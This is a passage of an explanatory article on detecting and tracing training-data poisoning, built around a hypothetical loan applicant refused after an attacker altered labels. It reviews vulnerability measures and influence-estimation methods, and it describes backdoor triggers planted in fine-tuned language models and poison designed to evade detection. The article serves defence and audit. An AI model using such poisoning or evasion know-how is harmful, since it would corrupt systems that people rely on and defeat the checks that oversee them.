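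This lower bound applies only to one particular set of weights. An attacker might need less poison to produce a different model that also refuses Marta. The formula also assumes that the attacker adds records, but Marta's attacker altered existing ones, which is easier.

| Measure | True label | Retraining | Clean training data | Weights of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic prediction accuracy | Needed | Many runs | Needed | Not needed |
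| Dominant prediction score | Not needed | Many runs | Needed | Not needed |
| Poisoning distance | Not needed | None | Not needed | Needed |
| Lower bound on the budget | Not needed | None | Needed | Needed |

### How well the measures predicted success

To test the first measure, Xu and colleagues took the 50 pictures with the highest accuracy (the stable ones) and the 50 with the lowest (the unstable ones) from each class of CIFAR-10. For each picture, they tried to make the model predict each of the nine wrong classes. For aeroplanes, the attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on the unstable pictures and 47.28% of the time on the stable ones. For dogs, the difference appeared only at budgets below 1%.

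In another test, attacks on stable pictures needed a much larger budget to succeed about as often as attacks on unstable ones. Attacks on the ten least stable pictures succeeded 70% of the time at a budget of 0.1%, while attacks on the ten most stable succeeded 63.8% of the time at 1% and 72.5% at 5%.

These comparisons use extreme cases, and the measures are much less informative about ordinary ones. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the success of gradient matching had a correlation of −0.144 with ergodic prediction accuracy, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and −0.095 with the dominant prediction score. Both measures correlated more strongly with the success of the bullseye polytope attack, at −0.511 and −0.390 respectively.

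Some of the gap between stable and unstable pictures may also not come from poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong class, the clean model already put the picture in that wrong class. Xu and colleagues left these combinations out when they tested poisoning distance and the budget bound, but they don't mention doing so when they compared stable and unstable pictures.

The main use of the distance and the budget bound was to find which wrong answer is easiest to produce. Each measure correctly ranked the easiest and hardest wrong classes for eight of the ten true classes. This ranking is less useful to a lender, whose model has only one wrong answer for each applicant.

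The lender should not use the finished model's confidence as a substitute for this measurement. In one test, a model's average confidence on a group of aeroplanes was 99.99%, yet attacks on them succeeded 90.5% of the time. Attacks on a more stable group, with an average confidence of 99.85%, succeeded 46.8% of the time.

The first measure failed on TinyImageNet. In one test, attacks succeeded least often (25%) on the pictures with the lowest accuracy and most often (84.4%) on those with middling accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training pictures per class, which made the models' answers erratic. They did not test the measures on tables of figures like the lender's.

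### The fewest labels that would change the result

For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues ask a more direct question: how few training labels must change before some straight boundary fits all the labels and also gives the target the answer the attacker wants? With $m$ training records, weights $w$ and a constant $b$, this number is

$$r = \min_{\substack{w,\,b\\ \operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x_t+b)=y_t}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x_i+b)\neq y_i\big].$$

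In Marta's case, the calculation searches all the straight boundaries that would put her on the refused side and finds the one that conflicts with the fewest labels. Changing those labels would make that boundary match every label.

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether $r$ is below a given number is NP-complete. No known algorithm for such a problem is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound on $r$.

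For the lower bound, they divide the training records into small groups, solve the problem exactly for each group with mixed-integer programming, and add up the answers. The best boundary for the whole dataset must make at least the minimum number of errors for each group, so the sum cannot exceed $r$. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label and train a classifier. If the classifier gives the target that label, the number of original labels it gets wrong is at least $r$.

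| Data | Training records | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The gap is wide, and averages don't show how much people differ. In the census data, the lower bound was zero for most people but above 500 for 5%.

Marta's attacker may need fewer or more false labels than $r$, even if $r$ is calculated exactly. Suppose the lender's model gets 8% of its 50,000 training labels wrong. Those 4,000 disagreements count towards $r$ even without any tampering, yet a few dozen false labels might be enough to move the trained boundary past Marta. The attacker could also need more than $r$ labels, because training may not produce the boundary the calculation found. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels counted in their upper bounds and retrained, the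 target got the attacker's answer 93% of the time for loans but only 17% of the time for digits.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, start from the trained model instead. They estimate how much each label change would move the target's prediction, add up the largest effects until the total should be enough to flip it, and retrain to check. On 21,120 loan records, they found a set of labels to change for 61% of test cases, and retraining confirmed the flip for 49%. The sets contained 67 labels on average, or 0.3% of the training data, far below the bounds on $r$ in the table. A set may still exist when this method doesn't find one.

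In the same study, Yang and colleagues raised the share of random false labels from zero to 30%. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, but the number of further label changes needed to change a prediction dropped clearly.

Least-squares regression, a common linear method that chooses weights to minimise the squared differences between scores and labels, allows an exact answer. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use the fact that a person's score under this method is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i z_i y_i$, where the numbers $z_i$ depend only on the inputs. Changing label $y_i$ moves the score by $2|z_i|$, so the worst attack changes the labels with the largest effects in the desired direction.

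Suppose an applicant's score is 0.04, and the 50 labels most useful to the attacker each have $|z_i| = 0.0005$. Each false label lowers the score by 0.001, so an attacker who can change 50 labels needs 41 of them to make the score negative and get the applicant refused.

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to US mortgage applications, with the lender's decision to approve or reject the loan as the label. If 0.1% of the labels could be changed, 6.1% of applicants could get the opposite result. With 1%, the figure was 38.7%. Checking 1,000 people took 37 seconds on a similar dataset of incomes. When they compared income predictions in five US states, predictions for men were harder to change than those for women in four of them, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Penalising large weights during training made predictions harder to change but somewhat less accurate.

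For neural networks, exact counts used to be practical only with a few hundred training records. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made them practical for standard image datasets, though only for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. The paper also uses the counts to strengthen certificates from votes, which normally assume that one false label can change any model's vote. If each of Marta's 34 approving models needed at least three false labels to change its vote, her certificate would cover 29 false labels instead of nine.

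### Retraining the lender's model 100 times

The lender can also retrain its model many times and count how often it refuses Marta. Training a weighted sum on the same records normally gives the same model every time, so the lender has to vary the data. For each run, it can draw 50,000 records at random from its 50,000, allowing repeats. About 37% of the records will be missing from any one draw, and others will appear twice or more.

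Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on samples of a dataset about re-offending. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. To measure such agreement, Cooper and colleagues use self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models give a person the same answer. If $B_0$ of $B$ models refuse and $B_1$ approve, it is

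$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

The following results are invented, and assume that the lender has data it can trust.

| Applicant | Refusals in 100 runs | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 12 | 0.79 |
| A borderline applicant | 50 | 0.49 |
| A stable applicant | 0 | 1.00 |

Marta's 12 refusals suggest a true refusal rate of about 6% to 20%. The lender's model might have refused her without any poisoning if its past borrowers had been slightly different. The borderline applicant's outcome is close to a coin toss, and the lender could send such cases to a loan officer. In one test on census records, Cooper and colleagues set aside everyone with a self-consistency below 0.75. The error rate was close to 40% among those people and 8% among the rest. The same threshold would allow Marta up to 14 refusals in 100, so she would narrowly avoid being set aside.

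An applicant with a count of zero can still be vulnerable. Random draws change thousands of records whose effects mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes that all push the score the same way. In the least-squares example, suppose a typical redraw moves a score by 0.012. All 100 models would probably approve the applicant with a score of 0.04, but 41 false labels would be enough to cause a refusal. On the same assumptions, Marta's 12 refusals correspond to a score of about 0.014, and 15 false labels would be enough to cause a refusal.

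### When the data are already suspect

Exposure is not evidence of an attack. If 6.1% of the lender's million applicants could be refused because of 50 false labels, as in the mortgage data, 61,000 people would be exposed even if nobody had attacked them.

The measures can also be misleading after an attack. Suppose the lender has only the poisoned records, and 97 of 100 retrained models refuse Marta. Her refusal looks stable, with a self-consistency of 0.94, because each draw contains an average of 50 copies of altered records and nearly every model has learned from them. An applicant who really is a bad risk would produce the same count. The dominant prediction score has the same weakness, and poisoning distance is meaningless if the model assumed to be clean already gives the result the attacker wanted. To use these measures, the lender needs records that the attacker could not reach,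 such as an older backup.

An exact count of label changes, like a certificate, is still useful on suspect data if the attacker changed only labels. If at least 60 labels would have to change to turn Marta's refusal into an approval, an attacker who changed at most 50 did not cause the refusal. If changing 30 would be enough, such an attacker could have caused it, but the count does not show that anyone did.

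## Tracing a decision back to its training records

Even if the attacker could have reached all of the lender's training data, the lender can work out which records led to Marta's refusal. A record's influence on her outcome is how much the outcome changes when the lender removes that record and retrains the model. The lender could measure this directly by retraining once for each of its 50,000 records. This would take about 14 hours for a weighted sum that trains in one second, but almost six years for a neural network that trains in an hour, so researchers estimate influence instead.

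The crude model, which judges applicants by the repayment rate of similar borrowers, shows two limits of this definition. First, no single record changes the decision about Marta, although two together do. After the attack, 41 of the 60 borrowers in her group are labeled "repaid", about 68%, and the lender requires 70%. If the lender removes one of the 19 defaults, the rate rises to 41 in 59, or 69.5%, and it still refuses her. If it removes two, the rate is 70.7% and it approves her. Second, the 12 genuine defaults have exactly the same influence as the seven false ones, because influence doesn't depend on whether a record is true.

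### Estimating the effect of removal

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an older statistical tool to neural networks. They calculate how the finished model would respond if one record counted very slightly less in training, and extrapolate from there to removing it completely. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on record $i$ at the final weights, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on Marta's file with the label the model gave her. With $n$ training records, the estimated rise in her loss when the lender removes record $i$ is

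$$I_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_i .$$

The gradient $g_i$ describes how the record pushes the weights, and $g_t$ describes how her loss changes when the weights move. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves. The same push moves the weights further where the loss is nearly flat, and multiplying by the inverse of $H$ accounts for this. The factor $1/n$ appears because each record is one of $n$.

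Marta's loss here measures how badly the model's score fits a refusal. A record with positive influence therefore supported the refusal, and one with negative influence worked against it. Some papers use the opposite sign, so anyone comparing two sets of scores should check the convention first.

Suppose a model scores each applicant by multiplying one number, income minus debts, by a weight. For Marta, that number is 2. The loss is half the squared difference between score and label. The 50 training records have an average squared input of 4, which is also the Hessian, and the poisoned data have produced a weight of −0.05. Marta scores −0.1, so the lender refuses her, and $g_t$ is 1.8.

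| Record | Income minus debts | Gradient | Estimated influence | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False default | 2 | 1.8 | 0.0162 | 0.0167 |
| Repaid loan | 2 | −2.2 | −0.0198 | −0.0200 |
| Genuine default | −3 | −3.45 | −0.0311 | −0.0319 |

For the false default, the calculation is 1.8 × 1.8 ÷ 4 ÷ 50 = 0.0162. The genuine default has a negative influence because it trains the model to predict default for people with more debts than income, which helps an applicant like Marta.

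Correcting a false record can change a score more than deleting it. If five of the records were false defaults like the first one, the lender would have to delete all five to bring Marta's score up to zero, but correcting the labels of three would be enough. Replacing $g_i$ with the record's current gradient minus its gradient with the true contents lets the formula estimate the effect of a correction. This estimate is more relevant to Marta's case, where the question is what the unaltered records would have produced.

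### Following the steps of training

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much Marta's loss fell each time the training program used a particular record. Let $B_j$ be the batch of $b$ records in step $j$, let $\eta_j$ be the step size, and let $g_i^{(j)}$ and $g_t^{(j)}$ be the two gradients just before that step. The sum is approximately

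$$\text{TracIn}_i \approx \sum_{j\,:\, i \in B_j} \frac{\eta_j}{b}\,\big\langle g_i^{(j)},\, g_t^{(j)}\big\rangle .$$

As in gradient matching, a training step on a record lowers Marta's loss when the record's gradient points in broadly the same direction as hers. Suppose the training program used the false default twice, at weights 0 and −0.05, with a step size of 0.1 and batches of ten. The products of the gradients are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, so the record's TracIn score is (0.1/10) × 7.24 = 0.072. The repaid loan's score is −0.080.

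TracIn measures how much each record contributed during a training run that has already happened. It doesn't calculate how the model would have turned out if a record had been missing. Its ideal version also assumes that training uses plain gradient descent on one record at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. A common variant, TracInCP, saves the weights at several checkpoints and computes the product for every record at each one, whether or not the record was in a recent batch.

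### Why the estimates overlook poison

If 50 records out of 50,000 changed Marta's outcome, they should be among the records that influenced it most. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested this on a deliberately easy case. They added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "aeroplane", to 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes. Networks trained with the zeros always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, while networks trained without them classified new zeros almost at random, so the 150 pictures were clearly responsible.

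None of four standard estimators consistently put the handwritten zeros among the five most influential pictures. Influence functions ranked pictures of frogs highest, although frogs had the other label.

The estimators failed because the networks had learned the zeros so well. A gradient is the product of how fast the loss changes with the network's output and how fast the output changes with the weights. When a network already fits a record confidently, the first of these is close to zero. With the logistic loss, it is 0.5 for a record on the decision boundary and about 0.007 for a record with a score of 5 on the correct side. Poison records tend to resemble one another, so training on one helps the network fit the others, and their loss becomes very low. In this test, it was often several orders of magnitude lower than the loss on the clean pictures.

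Influence functions use only the final weights, by which point the poison's loss is already low. TracIn also covers early training, before the network has learned the poison, but its scores depend on which batches the pictures happen to fall into. During the third pass through the data, the zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two identical pictures could get very different scores. TracInCP removes most of this effect and did best of the four methods.

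Hammoudeh and Lowd correct the problem by scaling every gradient to length one. Applied to TracInCP, this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\text{GAS}_i = \sum_{j \in T} \frac{\eta_j}{b}\ \frac{\big\langle g_i^{(j)},\, g_t^{(j)}\big\rangle}{\|g_i^{(j)}\|\,\|g_t^{(j)}\|},$$

where $T$ is the set of checkpoints. For example, suppose a model has two weights and Marta's gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A clean record with gradient (3, −1) has a product of 1.0 with it, and a poison record with gradient (0.03, 0.04) has a product of only 0.05. After scaling, the clean record's value is 0.32 and the poison's is 1.0, because the poison's gradient points in exactly the same direction as Marta's.

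With scaled gradients, the five highest-ranked pictures were consistently zeros. A second version, GAS-L, scales each layer of the network separately. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient, so they could outweigh the other layers.

The lender would learn little from applying GAS to a plain weighted sum. In such a model, each record's gradient is its file multiplied by a number. Scaling the gradient leaves only the file's direction and the label, so GAS would list the defaulters whose files are most similar to Marta's, whatever the model had learned. With the hinge loss, records that the model fits by a large enough margin have a gradient of zero, which cannot be scaled. The model is small enough that the lender can measure influence by retraining it instead.

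### Finding the target

Hammoudeh and Lowd also use influence to find out who the target is. Their procedure, FIT, looks for a prediction that depends strongly on an unusually large number of training records. Most predictions depend only a little on each of very many records.

1. Compute the GAS value of every training record for each case under examination.
2. For each case, convert the values into anomaly scores by subtracting their median and dividing by a measure of their spread.
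3. Take the $\kappa$-th largest anomaly score as the case's score, where $\kappa$ is a number chosen in advance.
4. Rank the cases. The one with the highest score is the most likely target.

The median and the measure of spread have to be robust, which means that a few extreme values barely affect them. The spread, $Q$, comes from the differences between all pairs of values. For $n$ values, it is

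$$Q = 2.2219 \times \text{the } r\text{-th smallest of } |v_i - v_l|, \qquad r = \binom{\lfloor n/2\rfloor + 1}{2}.$$

About a quarter of all pairs differ by less than this. The constant makes $Q$ equal the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Suppose seven records have the values −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 30 and 32, and the last two are poison. The median is 1, the sixth-smallest difference is 2, and $Q$ is 4.44. The two poisons get anomaly scores of 6.5 and 7.0. They would score only 1.4 and 1.5 with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, because the poisons raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

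With $\kappa=2$, this case's score is 6.5. A single odd record would not be enough to produce a high score, but an attack that used fewer than $\kappa$ records would be much harder to detect. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the ranking generally improved when they calculated the median and spread only from records with the predicted label, and compared each case only with others that got the same prediction. For Marta, the lender would score the influence of recorded defaults on her refusal and compare that score with the scores for other refusals. Her score alone would mean little, because the normal size of a score depends on the model and the data.

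### Removing records until the answer changes

Once the defender has a likely target, they remove every training record whose anomaly score for that target is above a cutoff, retrain the model from the same starting point, and check the target again. If the suspect answer remains, they recalculate all the influences, because the new model may have learned differently, and repeat the removal, perhaps with a lower cutoff. They continue until the answer changes.

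Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on two backdoors and two targeted poisoning attacks. The first backdoor was a burst of white noise at the start of spoken-digit recordings, and the second was a few changed pixels or a faint noise pattern in pictures. One poisoning attack altered film reviews so that a language model with 125 million weights misjudged a chosen phrase. The other was the convex polytope attack on a single picture. The table gives the results with GAS.

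| Attack | Poison in training data | Attack success before removal | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Picture backdoor | 1.5% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 0.07% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Picture poisoning | 0.2% | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

FIT identified the targets almost perfectly in the first three attacks. Picture poisoning is the closest to Marta's case because it has one target. Hammoudeh and Lowd report an average rank better than 1.25 for that target. They averaged one divided by the rank, which gave a value above 0.8, so an occasional bad miss hardly affects the result. For example, a target that ranked first three times out of four and fifth the other time would score 0.8, equivalent to a rank of 1.25, but its ordinary average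 rank would be 2.

For picture poisoning, removal cut the attack's success rate on the analysed target from 77.9% to zero. Each version of GAS removed at most 0.03% of the clean data, compared with 4.3% for the Deep k-NN filter. The success rate reached zero by design, because the cycle continues until the model's answer for the target changes. When the cycle stopped, GAS-L had removed only 58.6% of the poison, and the rest was still in the training data.

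For the two backdoors, the effect on other targets is a real test because the stopping rule did not apply to those targets. When the researchers used GAS to clean the data based on a single target, the backdoor's overall success fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for pictures.

Under this stopping rule, an approval for Marta at the end of the cycle would not be evidence of poisoning. In the experiments, the researchers knew that the target's answer was wrong, but the lender doesn't know whether Marta's refusal was. Removing enough of the records that support a correct refusal would eventually turn it into an approval too. In a separate test on clean data, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the records with the most influence on a correctly labelled picture, and the networks misclassified that picture more often than after random removal. An attacker could even plant records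 to provoke needless removals. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on removals, beyond which a person should investigate.

They also tested an attacker who knew the defence and designed the poisoned images to have low GAS values. The defence's score for ranking poison above clean data, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The target's average rank, calculated as before, went from 1.16 to 1.28. Depending on the classes involved, GAS removed between 17.5% and 85% of the poison, and at most 0.18% of the clean data, before the model's answer for the target changed.

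Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to fail against three kinds of attack. The first uses too few records compared with $\kappa$, and can succeed when the target is easy to change. If 15 false labels were enough to get a borderline applicant refused, the lender would need a $\kappa$ of 15 or less. The second makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, so its records are too common to be outliers. In the third, the attacker's records appear no more influential than clean ones. This is a serious possibility in loan data, since many genuine defaulters have files similar to Marta's.

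### Do the estimates work for language models?

If the lender uses a language model to draft its recommendations, estimating influence is much harder. The Koh and Liang formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around that minimum. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks. The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to invert, so researchers use approximations.

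In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues describe a controlled test they ran in November 2026. For each property they wanted to trace, such as a rule of grammar or a fact, they trained one model on a full collection of text and another on only the sentences without that property. They kept the questions that only the first model answered correctly, which is good evidence that the removed sentences made the difference. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly among more than five million.

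They used GPT-2 models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three estimators with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. GradSim measures the similarity of gradients and ignores the Hessian. TrackStar and K-FAC approximate the Hessian in different ways, and K-FAC is in theory the most faithful of the three. The table gives the results for the largest models.

| What the model had learned | Relevant sentences in the top ten, best estimator | Keyword search |
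|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "the boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

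K-FAC was the most consistent estimator and GradSim the weakest. The rankings relied on comparing a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one. An auditor often doesn't have such a pair, and for two of the four grammar rules the correct sentence alone was not enough.

A low percentage in the table does not always mean that the estimator was wrong. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. These sentences may still have helped the model answer, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not test this by removing the top-ranked sentences and retraining. They also trained each model only once, although influence estimates are sensitive to chance in training.

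Estimates also depend heavily on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal representations, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or shared words. The researchers tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two training documents another method would rank higher. The predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods came from the same family. Most pairs from different families stayed below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

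Even within the gradient family, adding the Hessian reordered the documents so much that the full rankings with and without it were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the methods with the true effect of removing data, so their results don't show which family is right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A lender could do the same to blame a particular broker for Marta's refusal.

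### Whether the scores predict what removal does

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to estimate which fine-tuning examples most encouraged four language models to admit that a question has no reliable answer, and which most discouraged them. To test these estimates, they retrained the models after deleting 2.5% of the examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction from the prediction.

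When the researchers kept the instructions in the same examples but rewrote the responses, the models' behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, more than when they rewrote random examples. So the scores had found relevant examples, even though they predicted the effect of deleting them poorly. Rosser and Lee reported a similar result in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026): filtering out examples with a trait, such as bold formatting or a liberal lean, often barely changed the fine-tuned model.

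Removal worked better in Kowal, Paulo and colleagues' *Concept Influence* (2026). They fine-tuned models on data such as bad medical advice, which made the models give malicious answers on other subjects too. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced this behaviour in every setting. But half of their training examples were harmful, compared with 0.1% in Marta's case.

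Some of the error arises because TracIn and similar methods assume plain gradient descent, while most developers train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over part of earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW. They compared its estimates with the true effect of leaving a record out of one training step, using rank correlation, where 1 means the estimates put all the records in the right order.

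| Model | Correlation, assuming plain gradient descent | Correlation, allowing for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, one billion weights | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The ranges cover different learning rates. The estimates were best at the lowest rates, because a straight-line approximation of each training step is more accurate when the step is small. The estimates were also better for records used late in training, since errors build up from when a record is used until training ends.

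### Finding backdoor examples

Finding a group of similar poisons is easier than predicting the effect of removing them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples. In 250 of these (5%), they had added a short trigger to the instruction and changed the sentiment of the response. The task was to find those 250 examples, given an output that the backdoor had caused.

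RepT describes each example by two lists of numbers joined together. One is the model's internal representation of the last token of the instruction. The other shows how the model's internal representation would have to change to make the first token of the response more likely. RepT ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity of their combined lists to the combined list for the suspect output.

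For all three models, on average at least 99.9% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned. For influence functions, 3% to 5% were poisoned, which is no better than picking examples at random. For LESS, a method based on the similarity of gradients, 5% to 10% were. In a related test on a model with 7 billion weights, RepT took 22 minutes and influence functions took 20 hours.

This is a strong result for anyone who already has an output caused by the backdoor. The poisoned examples all shared one trigger and one kind of response, which probably made them easy to group. RepT measures similarity and does not estimate how the output would change without the examples. If the 50 records in Marta's case had little in common except their effect on her, RepT might not find them. The lender also couldn't tell from the ranking alone whether the similar records were poison or files of similar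 people.

### Exact influence for one training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence function exactly instead of approximating it. They give each training record a weight of 1 and treat the whole training run as one long formula that turns these weights into a model. The method then works backwards through every step of the run to find out how a tiny change in each record's weight would change the output for one case. Let $\phi_i$ be the result for record $i$, and let $s$ be Marta's score. If the lender removed a set $R$ of records, her predicted score would be

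$$s - \sum_{i \in R} \phi_i .$$

If her score is −0.10 and the values for the 50 altered records add up to −0.16, her predicted score without them is 0.06, which is an approval. The lender calculates the values once and can then use them to predict the effect of removing any set of records. The prediction still assumes that effects add up, but it matched the results of retraining almost perfectly in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests.

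MAGIC keeps the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), it therefore predicts what would have happened in one particular run, while other methods predict what a newly started model would do on average. This suits a disputed decision, since one particular model refused Marta, but another run on the same data could give different values. The training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the data lead to small changes in the model. *MathaMAGICal* found that the validity of the results depends on how the developer trains the model.

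MAGIC's main drawback is that, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes, it computes a gradient back through the entire training run for every question. The lender would need one such pass to investigate one complaint. Searching a million applicants for unknown targets, as FIT does for smaller sets, would take a million passes. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many questions. MAGIC also requires the lender to have kept everything needed to repeat the training run.

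### What the pattern says about one refusal

Suppose a few dozen records have a much larger estimated influence on Marta's refusal than the rest. The lender should check those records first against payslips and bank statements, but their influence alone doesn't show that they are false. If Marta had a rare occupation, her prediction might depend heavily on the few earlier borrowers who shared it, even if every record were genuine. Among many thousands of refused applicants, some will also have an unusual pattern by chance. If the checks do find false records, the lender can correct them and retrain the model. If the retrained model approved Marta, that would be direct evidence that those records caused the refusal.

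If no record stands out, an attack is still possible. An ordinary estimator may have given the poisoned records low scores because the model learned them so well, or there may be too few of them for FIT to detect. If the model is small enough for accurate estimates, the lender can also check whether correcting the 50 recorded defaults with the largest effects would still leave Marta's score below zero. If it would, 50 false labels are an unlikely explanation. The exact calculation for least-squares regression could rule them out, but false incomes or debts would remain possible.

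When influence is spread thinly over thousands of records, the refusal looks like an ordinary decision based on many similar borrowers. The same pattern could also come from an administrator who altered 10% of the data, or from an estimator that is mostly noise. With a language model, the lender should compare methods from at least two families before drawing any conclusion. If one method ranks a broker's loans highest and the other ranks loans from a lender that the company bought, the rankings don't justify accusing either source. Sindlinger and colleagues mention unwarranted blame as a risk of using these scores.

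## Investigating one disputed decision

The lender can use influence scores to decide which records to check, but first it has to decide which outcome to investigate. Testing everyone for signs of poisoning would mostly produce false alarms. Suppose a test flags every real target and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If Marta is the only target among a million applicants, the test flags her and about 1,000 people who weren't targeted. At one day per case, an investigator would need more than four years to check them all.

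The same test is far more useful on a smaller group that is likely to include Marta. In the next table, she is one of 2,000 refused applicants who complain. Loan officers who haven't seen the model's output review all the complaints and would approve 100 of the applicants, including her.

| Group tested | People | Real targets | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
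| All applicants | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Refused applicants who complain | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Complainants whom loan officers would approve | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

The table's figures depend on the assumption that an attack took place. If the chance of an attack were only one in ten, the last figure would drop to about 50%. The false-alarm rate may also be higher among complainants, because many of them are close to the decision boundary.

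### The order of work

The lender should preserve the evidence first, because routine retraining may overwrite the model that refused Marta. The later steps narrow the possible causes.

| Step | Points to tampering | Points to ordinary error | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the model, the applicant's file, the data snapshot and the logs | The model or snapshot doesn't match its signed hash | The logs show that an outdated model was in use by mistake | Everything matches, since records may have been false before signing |
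| 2. Establish the right answer without the model | A clearly wrong refusal with no visible cause, though this is a weak sign | Her file contains a typing error | Loan officers disagree |
| 3. Reproduce the decision | Retraining on the snapshot gives a model that approves her | A rerun approves her, and the logs show a software fault | The refusal comes out the same |
| 4. Compare with models trained on separately sourced data | They nearly always approve her and rarely reverse similar refusals | They refuse her too | They are divided |
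| 5. Trace the influential records | Many of them turn out to be false | All of them turn out to be true | Some have high scores, but nobody can verify them |
| 6. Correct or remove those records and retrain | Correcting false records leads to an approval | Correcting every false record leaves the refusal in place | Removing genuine records has the same effect |
| 7. Trace the records' origin | One account changed records of borrowers like her | The errors affect all kinds of borrowers | The logs are missing |

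If the loan officers in step 2 would also refuse her, the refusal was probably right. The investigation can usually end there.

### Marta's complaint

The lender copies the model, the training program, the snapshot and the logs, along with Marta's file exactly as the model received it. All the hashes match. Two loan officers review her payslips and bank statements without seeing the model's answer, and both would approve her. The figures in her file are correct. An ordinary model error is still much more likely than an attack.

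The preserved model refuses her again, with a score of −0.023. Retraining on the snapshot gives the same weights, so the cause must be in the snapshot or in the way the lender trains its models.

A partner bank then trains the same kind of model on 20,000 of its own loans. In 100 runs on random redraws of those loans, Marta's application is rejected 14 times, compared with 97 times on the lender's data. The two banks have different customers, so the lender makes the same comparison for 200 other refused applicants with similar files. Only three show a gap that large, which makes Marta's case unusual but doesn't prove tampering.

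Next, the lender takes the 60 records with the most influence on her refusal. Of these, 52 are loans marked as defaults among the 9,000 from the smaller lender it bought. It could not check those labels against its own ledger, but old bank statements show that 47 of the 52 borrowers had repaid. Gupta and colleagues suggest also checking the smallest set of label changes that could reverse the decision. An applicant who finds a false label in that set has grounds to contest the outcome.

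The lender now retrains on several versions of the data.

| Change to the training data | Marta's score | Refusals in 100 redraws |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.023 | 97 |
| Remove 60 random records | −0.023 | 97 |
| Remove 60 genuine defaults by borrowers similar to Marta | −0.014 | 88 |
| Remove the 60 most influential records | +0.002 | 43 |
| Correct the 47 false labels | +0.011 | 18 |

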